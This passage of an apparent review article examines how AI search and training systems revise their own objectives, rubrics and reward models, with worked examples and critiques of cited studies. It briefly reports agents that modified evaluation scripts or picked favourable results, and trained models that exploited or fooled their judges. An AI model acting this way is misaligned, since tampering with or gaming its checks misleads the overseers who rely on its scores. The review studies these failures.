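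A control of the same size might not be conclusive. Even if 28 compounds from the fixed-objective search had produced no hits, chance could explain the difference, because with two equally good searches all four hits would still come from SAGA's compounds about 6% of the time. The tests measured growth and toxicity but not how quickly the body breaks a compound down, so they provide no evidence about the metabolic-stability score.

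In a second task, SAGA designed nanobodies, small antibody fragments, to bind PD-L1, a protein that many tumours use to evade the immune system. Of 24 designs tested, three bound to it, with dissociation constants between 300 and 400 nanomolar (a lower constant means tighter binding). The predicted structure of the best one contains an unusual helix. Du and colleagues present this as a sign that SAGA can explore new kinds of design, but a scientist had made such a helix a requirement in the co-pilot run.

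This task also tested the evaluator. SAGA's combined score ranked the three binders above the other designs more often than chance would predict ($p = 0.03$), while none of the individual measures did so significantly. This is the right kind of test for a new evaluator, but it included only three binders, and the result would probably not have been significant if one of them had ranked a few places lower. The experiment again lacked a control set of designs from the search with fixed objectives.

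### Combining objectives by agreement

SAGA's planner decides which objectives to keep and how to weight them. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) instead keep every objective their agents write and combine them by vote. Their task is to find fast solvers for 3-SAT, a problem in which many conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, must all hold at once. A solver that is fast with 100 variables may be far too slow with 2,000, and testing on large problems takes a lot of computing, so it is unclear how to score a solver from small tests.

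One agent writes objectives, each a program that turns test results into a score. To compare two objectives, the system uses Kendall's $\tau$, the share of candidate pairs that they put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The weight of objective $i$ is

$$w_i = \max(\text{median}_k\, \tau_{ik},\ 0) \cdot \lambda^{\text{age}_i}, \quad \text{with } \lambda = 0.9,$$

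scaled so that all the weights add up to 1. In this formula $\lambda$ is just a number that makes old objectives count less. An objective from ten rounds ago has about 35% of the weight of a new one with the same agreement. The final ranking is a weighted Borda count, in which each objective awards points by rank and the system adds up the points using these weights.

Suppose a search for sorting programs has three objectives that reward speed, low memory use and short code, and a fourth that measures how many of the input's items appear in the output. On each objective, the top-ranked program gets 1 point and the next three get 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

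| What the program returns | Speed | Memory | Short code | Items kept | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an empty list | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| only the first item | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| the first half of the list, sorted | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.22 |
| the whole list, sorted | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.11 |

Speed and memory rank the programs identically, so their $\tau$ is 1. Code length orders one of the six pairs differently, so its $\tau$ with each of them is 0.67. The objective for items kept has a $\tau$ of −1 with speed and memory and −0.67 with code length. Its median is −1, so the formula gives it a weight of zero. The other three objectives each have a median of 0.67, so if they are equally old, each gets a third of the vote.

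The fourth objective is the only one here that measures what the others omit, so by removing it the method puts the correct program last. Removal would be right if the objective were a mistake, but the rankings would look the same, so agreement between them cannot show whether to remove it. Even if all four objectives counted equally, the empty list would win by 0.75 to 0.33. A requirement that every acceptable candidate must meet works better as a condition than as one score among several. SAGA allows pass-or-fail objectives, and in the antibiotic task it multiplies the scores, so a zero on any objective makes the total zero.

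Zhang and colleagues recognise that a majority of similar objectives can become an "echo chamber". To counter this, they use a meta-agent, a language model that periodically reviews the objectives against the research goal and rescales their weights. The meta-agent can reduce the majority's influence, but it cannot directly restore a dissenting objective whose weight is zero, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. It could ask for more objectives like the dissenting one until they outnumbered the rest, but the outcome would then depend on how many versions of each idea the agents had written, which has little to do with the idea's importance.

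In the actual search, the agents accumulated 42 objectives. Of these, 23 similar ones had 74% of the weight, and the meta-agent's multipliers raised this to 90%. One objective's median agreement was negative, so it was given no weight. It penalised solvers that seemed likely to exceed their computing budget at the next problem size, and nobody tested whether it was right.

Several objectives also shared an implementation error. They estimated the cost of restarting a solver after a failure by adding

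$$\frac{u}{1 - u} B$$

to its step count, where $B$ is the step budget and $u$ is the share of problems left unsolved. But the test program stopped as soon as more than half the problems were solved, so successful solvers usually had a recorded $u$ of 0.49. The formula then added 96% of the budget to the cost of even a very fast solver. Objectives that copy this mistake from one another also tend to agree, which raises their weights.

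All 42 objectives also used results from the same kind of test problem, built around a hidden, or "planted", solution. The written goal was to solve large, hard 3-SAT problems in general. On the largest planted problems, the leading solver from the consensus search beat a tuned version of the original solver by a factor of more than 38. On hard 640-variable problems without a planted solution, it took 123,702 steps, compared with 71,061 for the tuned original. No weighting of the objectives could have revealed this weakness, because none of them included results from such problems.

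### Consensus compared with a fixed objective

Unlike most work in this area, *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* includes runs in which the objective never changes. These runs use an expert objective, written by a person, that predicts how much computation a solver needs at 2,000 variables from its results on smaller problems. The comparison uses "reach", the largest size at which a solver finishes more than half of 100 test problems within a set budget. The original search started from a solver with a recorded reach of 320, and all the other runs started from one with a reach of 453.

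| Objectives guiding the search | New designs | Final reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expert objective, first run | 166 | 2,560 |
| Fixed expert objective, second run | 166 | 640 |
| Consensus | 166 | 1,280 |
| Consensus without the meta-agent | 166 | 905 |
| Consensus, original search | 414 in the combined archive | 1,810 |

The first fixed-objective run found the fastest solver in the study. At 1,810 variables it took a median of 68,000 steps, compared with 113,000 and 125,000 for the two leading solvers from the original consensus search. The second run did much worse than consensus.

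The test sizes grow by a factor of about 1.4, so 2,560 is two steps above the 1,280 that consensus reached and 640 is two steps below it. After 56 designs, consensus was also between the two fixed-objective results, at 905 compared with 1,280 and 640. These runs provide no evidence that consensus does better on average. Consensus might give steadier results, but we can't tell how much its results vary from one run under matched conditions. The original search is not a second matched run, because it combined selected designs from several earlier searches.

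The comparison may slightly favour consensus, because many of the later objectives rewarded reach directly and the expert objective did not. Three other fixed objectives ended at 453 or 905. Zhang and colleagues chose these three because earlier results suggested they would mislead a search, so they are not typical of what an expert would write.

The evidence is better that consensus can correct a particular misjudgement. The fixed expert objective ranked one solver second in the original archive because the solver's costs at small sizes followed a smooth, promising curve, even though it had no results beyond 320 variables. Consensus ranked it 172nd, since other objectives gave credit only for sizes a solver had handled. The expert objective therefore had a gap, although a search using it still found the best solver.

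In preliminary experiments with fewer restrictions, some agents modified the evaluation scripts or selected favourable results. In the main experiments, the agents could write new objectives but could not change the tests that supplied the data.

### Breaking a request into checks

MADE writes its objectives only once, before the search begins. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, designed it for requests that have no computable score. One agent breaks the request into sub-requirements that a judge can check separately. "Is this chart good?" might become "Is the chart a scatter plot?" and "Does the title exist?" A creator agent produces candidates, and the judge marks each requirement as met or not met and explains what is wrong. A candidate's score is the share of requirements it meets:

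$$g(v) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i, \quad v_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The better half of the population become parents, and the creator uses the judge's comments to revise them. The experiments used four candidates and three rounds of revision.

DevAI is a benchmark of software projects whose requirements can depend on one another. MADE met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for GPT-Pilot, the best of three existing coding systems. The best of MADE's initial candidates met 48.5%, so the three rounds of revision account for about 13 points of its 22-point lead over GPT-Pilot.

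The share of projects with every requirement met went the other way:

| System | Requirements met | Whole projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Pilot | 39.9% | 5.45% |
| MADE before revision | 48.5% | 3.64% |
| MADE after three rounds | 61.9% | 1.82% |

These completion rates are consistent with three, two and one projects out of 55, so chance could explain the decline. But the scoring rule also allows completion to fall while the score rises, because a revision gains points if it satisfies two minor requirements and breaks an essential one. Someone who asked for a working program might prefer the earlier version.

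MADE raised the share of answers that met every constraint from 72% to 95% on a set of difficult instructions. On a test of reasoning and planning, the average score rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, but those scores came from the same judge that guided the search. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the scoring on the same charts, the judge's scores were highly consistent, although this does not show that they were correct.

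Removing the judge's written comments lowered the score on a chart-drawing benchmark from 59.85 to 54.30 out of 100, so the comments seem to help. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from breaking the request into parts, because there is no comparable test in which the same judge scores the whole request without a list.

The sub-requirements preserve the request only if every output that meets all of them would satisfy the user. A chart can be a scatter plot with a title and still be unreadable because its labels overlap. Adding a check for overlapping labels would fix this, but some qualities, such as whether the chart makes its main point clear, depend on how the parts work together. When it decomposes the request, the agent can also decide something the user left open. If the user had not chosen a type of chart, the agent chose one for them by writing "Is the chart a scatter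 plot?", and every later candidate of another type lost a point.

SAGA's planner can revise its list after seeing the candidates, but MADE's list stays fixed throughout the search. One way to test such a list would be to show people pairs of outputs, ask which better answers the original request, and look for cases where they prefer the output that meets fewer sub-requirements. If people agreed in these cases, the list would have a missing item or a wrong weight, and if they disagreed, the request would have left something undecided.

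## Experiments with rubrics and reward models revised as the model improves

Most of the systems above leave the language model unchanged and search for better programs, prompts or molecules. A score can also be used to train the model itself, by adjusting its weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. As training continues, the model writes answers unlike any the evaluator's author had seen, and gaps in the evaluator that were harmless at first can begin to matter. Researchers first measured this effect with reward models, and now also revise written rubrics during training.

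### Over-optimising a fixed reward model

To find out when a reward model stops being a good guide, researchers need the true scores of many answers, which would be expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

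They measured how far the language model had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial model:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right].$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the optimised model gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)$ is the probability that the initial model does. The divergence is zero if these probabilities are the same for every answer. If each answer the model now gives has become ten times as likely as before, the divergence is $\log 10$, or about 2.3.

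The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

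The second formula is for reinforcement learning, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. In both, the gold score rises and then falls. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the best-of-$n$ gain peaks at 1 when $d = 2$ and falls to zero at $d = 4$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

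The theorem about incomplete proxies gives conditions for an eventual decline but not its timing. These formulas give the timing for one experimental setup. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline came later. More preference data also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for its effect. Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits those methods.

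### Retraining the reward model

A common remedy is to collect new preferences on the current model's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Each round then adds $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \log(d/k))$, which gives a total of

$$d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

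Going from one round to four adds about $1.39\beta d$, and going from four to sixteen adds the same amount. The formula must fail at some point, because it predicts unlimited gains from splitting the same distance into ever more rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, again with a large reward model in place of people. After one round of reward-model training, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at such divergences, at least when the language model restarted from its initial weights each round. The improvements shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

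Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked best, partly because this gave it more data. But a reward model trained only on the latest round's preferences also prevented the collapse, with no more data than the first reward model had, so preferences about the optimised model's own answers are especially useful.

A better reward model could not always repair a language model that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. In a program search, a researcher can rescore old candidates after fixing the evaluator. The equivalent precaution in training is to keep the earlier weights and be willing to return to them.

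The gold model stayed the same throughout these experiments, so retraining corrected implementation errors, meaning errors in copying a fixed standard. If the gold model had left out something people want, no number of retraining rounds would have revealed it.

### Why a fixed rubric stops helping

With a rubric, the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. Many systems train on it with a method called GRPO, which generates a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

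$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If every answer in a group meets every criterion, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. If the rewards differ only because the judge made a mistake, dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies the mistake.

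*RARE* (2026), which trains models to write scripts, tracked the share of its initial criteria on which all eight scripts in a group had at some point received full credit. This share rose more steeply later in training. Full credit could mean that the work is finished only if the rubric lists everything that matters, which it usually doesn't. The model's answers can show what is missing. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a research assistant that began to put irrelevant Python code in its answers, which no criterion forbade. The training system compares answers and writes new criteria from the differences between them. One of these criteria penalised the code, and fewer answers contained it as training went on.

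*RARE* also tests a rubric revision directly. It continues training two copies of the model from each of three checkpoints, on the same data in the same order, one with the original rubric and one with a revised version. The revised rubric led to better scripts at all three checkpoints, as measured by fixed metrics.

### Choosing a rubric without using the model's score

A system that revises rubrics automatically needs a rule for accepting revisions. Suppose a model's medical answers are always accurate and clear, but only 30% of them warn about drugs the patient should not take. A rubric that weights these three requirements equally gives an average score of 0.77. Removing the warning requirement raises the average to 1, so a system that accepts any revision that raises the current model's score would remove it.

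*DecoEvo* replaces the score with two audits. Its language model stays frozen, and the system revises two sets of written instructions, one for answering questions and one for writing a rubric for each question. The audits work as follows:

- In the structural audit, an auditor reads the question, the rubric and a general description of the task, but no answers or scores. It rates how adequate the rubric is and names what is missing.
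- In the near-tie audit, the system finds pairs of answers to which the rubric gives almost equal scores. An auditor decides which answer is better, or that they are equivalent, before it sees the rubric. It then reads the rubric and suggests what would have separated them.

The system turns the suggestions into new rubric-writing instructions and tests them on other questions. It measures the average adequacy rating and the share of near-ties in which the new rubric puts the auditor's preferred answer ahead by a set margin. It accepts the new instructions if at least one measure clearly improves and neither gets noticeably worse.

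The comparison method that coupled the two sides' scores used the same audits and proposals but accepted a rubric writer if it raised the current model's score. The table gives each benchmark's official score for GPT-4o, averaged over five runs:

| Benchmark | No optimisation | Fixed rubric writer | Rubric writer accepted by score | DecoEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 40.9 | 41.7 | 40.3 | 45.3 |
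| LLMEval-Med | 56.5 | 57.6 | 53.0 | 60.2 |
| WritingBench | 62.8 | 63.9 | 63.5 | 66.1 |
| Creative Writing | 80.0 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| ResearchQA | 65.6 | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.7 |

DecoEvo also came first on all five benchmarks with two smaller models. A variant that accepted rubric writers by score did worse than one that never revised them in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The score-based variant differed from DecoEvo only in its acceptance rule, so this is strong evidence that the rule matters.

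About half of DecoEvo's gain over a fixed rubric writer came from better feedback on the answers. When the system passed the audits' findings straight to the solver and left the rubric writer unchanged, the HealthBench score reached 43.7, which accounts for 2.0 points of the 3.6-point gain. The share was also about half with the two smaller models.

DecoEvo's revised rubrics became more like the official ones, which the optimisation never used. On HealthBench, they covered 51.4% of the official criteria, compared with 37.8% for the fixed writer's rubrics and 32.1% when the score decided. However, the near-tie audit can turn a matter of taste into a requirement. If experts would disagree about which of two answers is better, the auditor's choice still becomes a criterion unless the auditor calls the answers equivalent.

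### Training a model and its rubric writer together

Two other systems from 2026 change the model's weights and train a second model to write the rubrics. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts both models from the same base model. For each medical question, the first model writes several answers, the second writes several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer under every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

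A rubric's reward has four equal parts. It earns more if its scores for the answers are spread out, if its criteria differ from one another, if it resembles a reference rubric written in advance, and if using it to revise an answer raises that answer's score on the reference rubric. The reference rubrics serve as an anchor, but a new criterion doesn't have to pass a separate test to be admitted.

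The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters. All the training runs with rubrics started from the model in the second row, which had first learned to imitate a stronger model's answers.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Imitation only | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
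| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without references | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Fixed rubrics improved the medical benchmark used for training but made the other three results worse. EvoRubrics improved all four compared with imitation alone. With an 8-billion-parameter model, its lead over fixed rubrics on HealthBench Hard shrank from about 9 points to 4.

Changing the rubric is not enough by itself. OnlineRubrics, an earlier method that also revises rubrics during training, scored only 8.0 on HealthBench Hard with the smaller model. When Ding and colleagues stopped training their rubric writer, it still produced better results than the fixed reference rubrics. So some of the gain comes from using several rubrics written by a similar model, whether or not that model keeps improving.

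Each experiment ran only once, with the same judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, for training and evaluation. The other benchmarks can show whether training made the model worse at other tasks, but a model that had learned to exploit this judge might score well on them too.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) shows the rubric writer the answers before it writes the rubric, and rewards it for criteria that only some of the answers meet. A criterion met by a share $v$ of the answers scores $v(1-v)$, weighted by its importance in the rubric. If four of eight answers meet a criterion, it scores 0.25 before weighting, and if all or none do, it scores zero.

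This reward doesn't measure quality, since the criterion "contains a dangerous error" divides the answers just as well as "contains no dangerous error". The system therefore also applies each rubric to a separate ranked list of answers and rewards the writer when the scores match the ranking. The ranked lists are an anchor, much like the human grades that the Red Queen Gödel Machine uses to test new judges.

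The rubric writer's accuracy on six sets of human or model preferences averaged 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the ranked lists and 52.7% without the reward for dividing answers. The lists had a surprisingly small effect, perhaps because a language model asked for criteria already writes mostly sensible ones.

The accuracy figures may also exaggerate how much the rubric writer learned about quality. Before training, it chose the better of two answers on one benchmark only 36.4% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so ties apparently count as errors, and even breaking them at random would raise its accuracy. On a benchmark that ranks several answers, its accuracy at picking the best one rose from 17.8% to 51.2%, but a measure of the whole ranking rose only from 0.894 to 0.898.

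The answering model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, rose from 38.5% to 67.1%, compared with 58.5% after training on fixed rubrics from a model with 235 billion parameters. Its score on WritingBench rose from 57.8 to 64.3, compared with 61.6 using the fixed rubrics. The fixed rubrics were written without access to the answers, so these comparisons don't separate the benefit of that access from the benefit of retraining the rubric writer.

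In a second round of training, the same improved model was trained with either an updated rubric writer or the writer from the previous round. The updated writer produced larger gains on all four writing and conversation benchmarks. Both writers saw the answers, so the advantage came from updating the writer.

### Coders and testers trained together

Programs allow a stricter check because a computer can run them. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents CURE, in which one model writes both solutions to programming tasks and new tests to check those solutions. Each task also comes with trusted tests. A solution earns a reward equal to the number of these it passes, and counts as correct if it passes them all.

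Let $W$ be the number of incorrect solutions, and $W_{\text{pass}}$ the number of these that pass a new test. The test's reward is

$$cW - W_{\text{pass}},$$

where $c$ is 1 if every correct solution passes the test and 0 otherwise. (The printed formula multiplies over all solutions, which would always cancel the bonus, so the product presumably covers only the correct ones.) With two correct solutions and three incorrect ones, the rewards are:

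| New test | Correct solutions that pass | Incorrect solutions that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right expected output, difficult input | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Right expected output, easy input | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong expected output that no solution gives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong expected output that the incorrect solutions share | 0 | 3 | −3 |

A test with the wrong expected output therefore earns no bonus, and loses points if it confirms a common mistake. It also cannot mislead the coder directly, because only the trusted tests affect a solution's reward.

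A faulty solution that passes all the trusted tests still counts as correct, so a new test that exposes the fault loses its bonus. The rule also needs at least one correct solution. Without one, $c$ would be 1 for every test, and a test with a nonsensical expected output would receive the maximum because no solution would pass it.

### One model as author and judge

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers, scores them itself and then learns to prefer the ones it scored highest. This needs no labels or trusted tests, but the model is likely to miss the same flaws when scoring as when writing. If it slightly overrates long answers, for example, each round may make its answers longer without correcting the bias.

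Ding and colleagues' version without references comes close to this arrangement, although a separate model still applied the criteria. It rewarded a rubric when revising an answer to follow it raised the answer's score on that same rubric. The model improved on HealthBench Hard, its training task, but did worse than the untrained model on the other three benchmarks. The rubric writer became much better at comparing answers about safety, and they suggest that it had drifted towards the safety concerns common in medical data. They describe the results as meaningful gains, which is true only of the medical benchmark and some comparisons between answers.

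The runs in *DecoEvo* that accepted rubric writers by score provide more evidence of drift. In these runs, one frozen model answered the questions, wrote the rubrics and applied them. They scored below the unoptimised model in 7 of the 15 combinations, even though the audits had proposed sensible revisions. DecoEvo itself also used one model for every role and improved throughout, so sharing a model does not always cause harm, and the damage in these experiments depended on what the system rewarded.

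### Higher scores and better answers

A model can score higher on a rubric without writing better answers, either because the judge credits criteria that the answers do not meet or because the rubric leaves something out. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the first effect by grading each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the gap between their scores grows, the model is learning to satisfy the training judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three strong models for the same purpose and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree.

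*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such work, reports that training against a weak medical judge raised the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly from 39% to 65%. Training against a strong judge showed no such trend. But more accurate judging did not fix the rubric's omissions, and judges who compared the answers without a rubric still preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts.

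Another language model is not always an independent test either. The same review describes models trained against reasoning judges. The models' answers also fooled the gold judge and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Even with identical rubrics, the strength of a result can depend on the choice of judge. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two judges compare research assistants from Google and OpenAI. Both rated Google's higher, but the difference was statistically significant with only one of the judges.

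Some studies include human or executable checks. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) revises rubrics for how well agents follow written procedures, and accepts a change only if it helps on runs that the reviser has not seen. The rubrics' coverage of the key points in a human reference rose from 71.6% to 83.7%. This is direct evidence that the rubrics improved, but it does not show how much an agent trained with them would gain.

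*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* reports that its trained models also improved on mathematics, science and coding questions with checkable answers. WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, tested a larger model trained by the same method on its search users. People searched more, spent longer on the service and gave more positive responses than with the previous model, but the company withheld the figures. Longer visits could also mean answers took more effort to use.

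These results make it unlikely that the gains came only from pleasing a judge. But the checkable questions compared the trained models with the initial one, and the WeChat test compared the new model with the one already in use. Neither included a model trained in the same way with a fixed rubric, so neither shows how much revising the rubric contributed. DecoEvo's experiment and the paired runs in RARE isolate the effect of revision but measure it with automatic graders. Adding human raters would make the test stronger, though people may also change their criteria as they read the answers.

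## Studies of how people settle what counts as progress

Human raters can check an evaluator only against what they want, and they may not know what that is when they start. In studies of people grading outputs, designing products and breeding pictures, participants' aims often changed as they saw results.

### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, asked nine people who build software with language models to write an evaluator for a fairly simple task. For each of 100 tweets, a model had to list up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, and leave out hashtags. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes several possible checks for each one and keeps the check that best matches the user's "good" and "bad" grades. They had up to 40 minutes and were asked to think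 aloud.

At least five of the nine participants wanted to revise their criteria while grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade, but they also find out what their criteria are by grading.

Some participants added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, which is the usual way to repair an omission. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided to pass outputs in which most items were proper nouns. They may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to suit the model. Showing them outputs from a better model would help distinguish these explanations, because they would probably raise their standard again if they had lowered it to suit the model.

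The instruction about hashtags was ambiguous. If a tweet included "#Nike", one participant wanted Nike left off the list, while another wanted it listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which looked for the hashtag character. This check matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. More grading could not have fixed the mismatch, because all the checks EvalGen had written were based on the same interpretation of the instruction.

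One participant twice gave a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. An anchor built from such grades would preserve a standard that the grader no longer holds.

When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, the participants answered from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8. The study had no comparison group, and its participants were volunteers who mostly worked on a task that was not their own. It shows that criteria drift happens, but nine people are too few to show how common it is.

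Later tools build on this finding. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which helps people derive scoring rules from examples. Assigning scores is harder than judging pass or fail, because users have to work out what separates one score from the next, and their rules have to cover every input.

### Changing standards and noisy ratings

Someone who grades the same work differently a month later may have changed their standards or may just be inconsistent. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea was the same in both rounds, but the participants did not know it would be repeated.

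On a scale from 0 to 10, the repeated idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be chance. Individual ratings varied much more. The standard error of a single rating was 1.585 points, and since both ratings contain error, one person's rating would have to move by more than

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.585 \approx 4.4$$

points before anyone could be confident that the person's view had changed. The importance that participants attached to qualities such as originality and clarity showed no significant change.

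Between the rounds, the researchers tuned an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second round. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first six. After subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16 points, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain did not last.

The data don't support a conclusion this strong. The correction relies on one noisy pair of ratings per person, and the interval around the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original gain. Also, almost half of the AI ideas appeared in both rounds, which would hide part of any improvement.

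Inconsistent use of a fixed standard explains the results about as well as a change in the standard does. Collecting more ratings would reduce the noise from inconsistent grading, but if the standard has changed, the old ratings are out of date. Regrading several old candidates in each round, rather than just one candidate, would make it easier to tell which is happening.

### Problems that depend on their solutions

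Planners and designers described something like criteria drift long before language models existed. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, called the problems of social policy "wicked". They argued that nobody can state such a problem fully before having some idea of the solution. For example, someone who explains poverty as a lack of income will look for a remedy in wages and jobs, while someone who traces the low income to a lack of skills will look partly to education.

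Rittel and Webber also held that answers to wicked problems are better or worse rather than true or false, and that a society with many different values has no undisputed public good to judge them by. They argued this from the nature of planning and did not test it by experiment. One part of their argument applies poorly to program search, because a search can discard its candidates, while a city has to live with a motorway once it is built.

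Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, recorded people revising a problem. They asked nine industrial designers, each with at least five years' experience, to design a litter system for a new Dutch train. Each designer had two and a half hours and thought aloud while working. Five design teachers later graded the results.

None of the designers treated the brief as fixed. One considered replacing the bins with a hole in the floor, then learned that the train's toilets already emptied onto the track through such a hole. He found this so backward that he made changing it one of his goals. He began to design a container that would suck in litter and compress it, and asked to discuss his reading of the brief with the railway. Another widened the task from a bin to a whole system, then narrowed it again and dropped the idea of combining the bin with a seat because time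 was short. People therefore change their goals because they lack time as well as because they understand the problem better.

All nine designers thought of collecting newspapers separately, then reconsidered the problem in light of that idea. They all believed the idea was original, although 21 students in an earlier study had also thought of it, and the background material included the fact that newspapers made up 40% of the bins' contents. A new requirement can feel like a personal discovery even when the available information leads almost everyone to it.

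The designers who questioned the toilets and widened the task received the two highest overall grades, 6.6 and 7.0 out of 10. But every designer revised the brief, so the study cannot show that revising it leads to better designs. Kruger and Cross, who also analysed recordings of nine experienced designers, found no straightforward relation between a designer's strategy and the overall quality of the solution.

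### Pictures bred without a target

Picbreeder took revision further, because its users did not need a goal. The website showed a visitor a set of pictures, each drawn by a small evolved program. The visitor picked the ones they liked, and the site varied those programs to make the next set. Visitors could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it. Stanley, who helped create the site, was breeding from another visitor's alien face when he noticed that the eyes had begun to look like wheels, and he went on to breed a car.

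Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation*, then gave an automatic search pictures from the site as explicit targets. The search failed to reproduce them, even though it used the same kind of evolution that had produced them. An alien face does not look much like a car, so a search that rewards resemblance to a car is unlikely to keep one.

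The comparison is somewhat unfair to the search. Picbreeder's visitors only had to reach some picture they liked, while the search had to reach a particular picture that somebody had chosen afterwards. Visitors asked to breed that same picture from scratch might also have failed. Resemblance is also only one possible score, and a better one might have rewarded useful intermediate pictures.

The result still supports letting the goal change when many different outcomes would be welcome. It is less useful to an engineer who needs a faster scheduler, because a program that does something else well would not solve their problem.

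### Combining stakeholders' preferences at a food charity

A Picbreeder visitor who disliked a picture could breed from another one, but a group that shares an evaluator has to agree on what it rewards. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) worked on this problem in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that distribute it. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves the volunteers' time, but organisations in poorer areas may need it more. The researchers asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to help design the algorithm that recommends where each donation should go:

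1. Participants chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and the time since their last donation. The system learned a model of each person's preferences from these choices.
2. Participants also wrote an explicit rule that gave points for each factor.
3. They looked at how the learned model and the written rule behaved, and chose the one that represented them better.
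4. For each new donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings using a Borda count, which gives points by rank.
5. The charity's staff saw a shortlist of the leading recipients and made the final decision.

Participants generally felt that their models represented their beliefs. In a test on past donations, the algorithm favoured recipients in needier areas more than the staff had, without making trips longer. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the staff made decisions.

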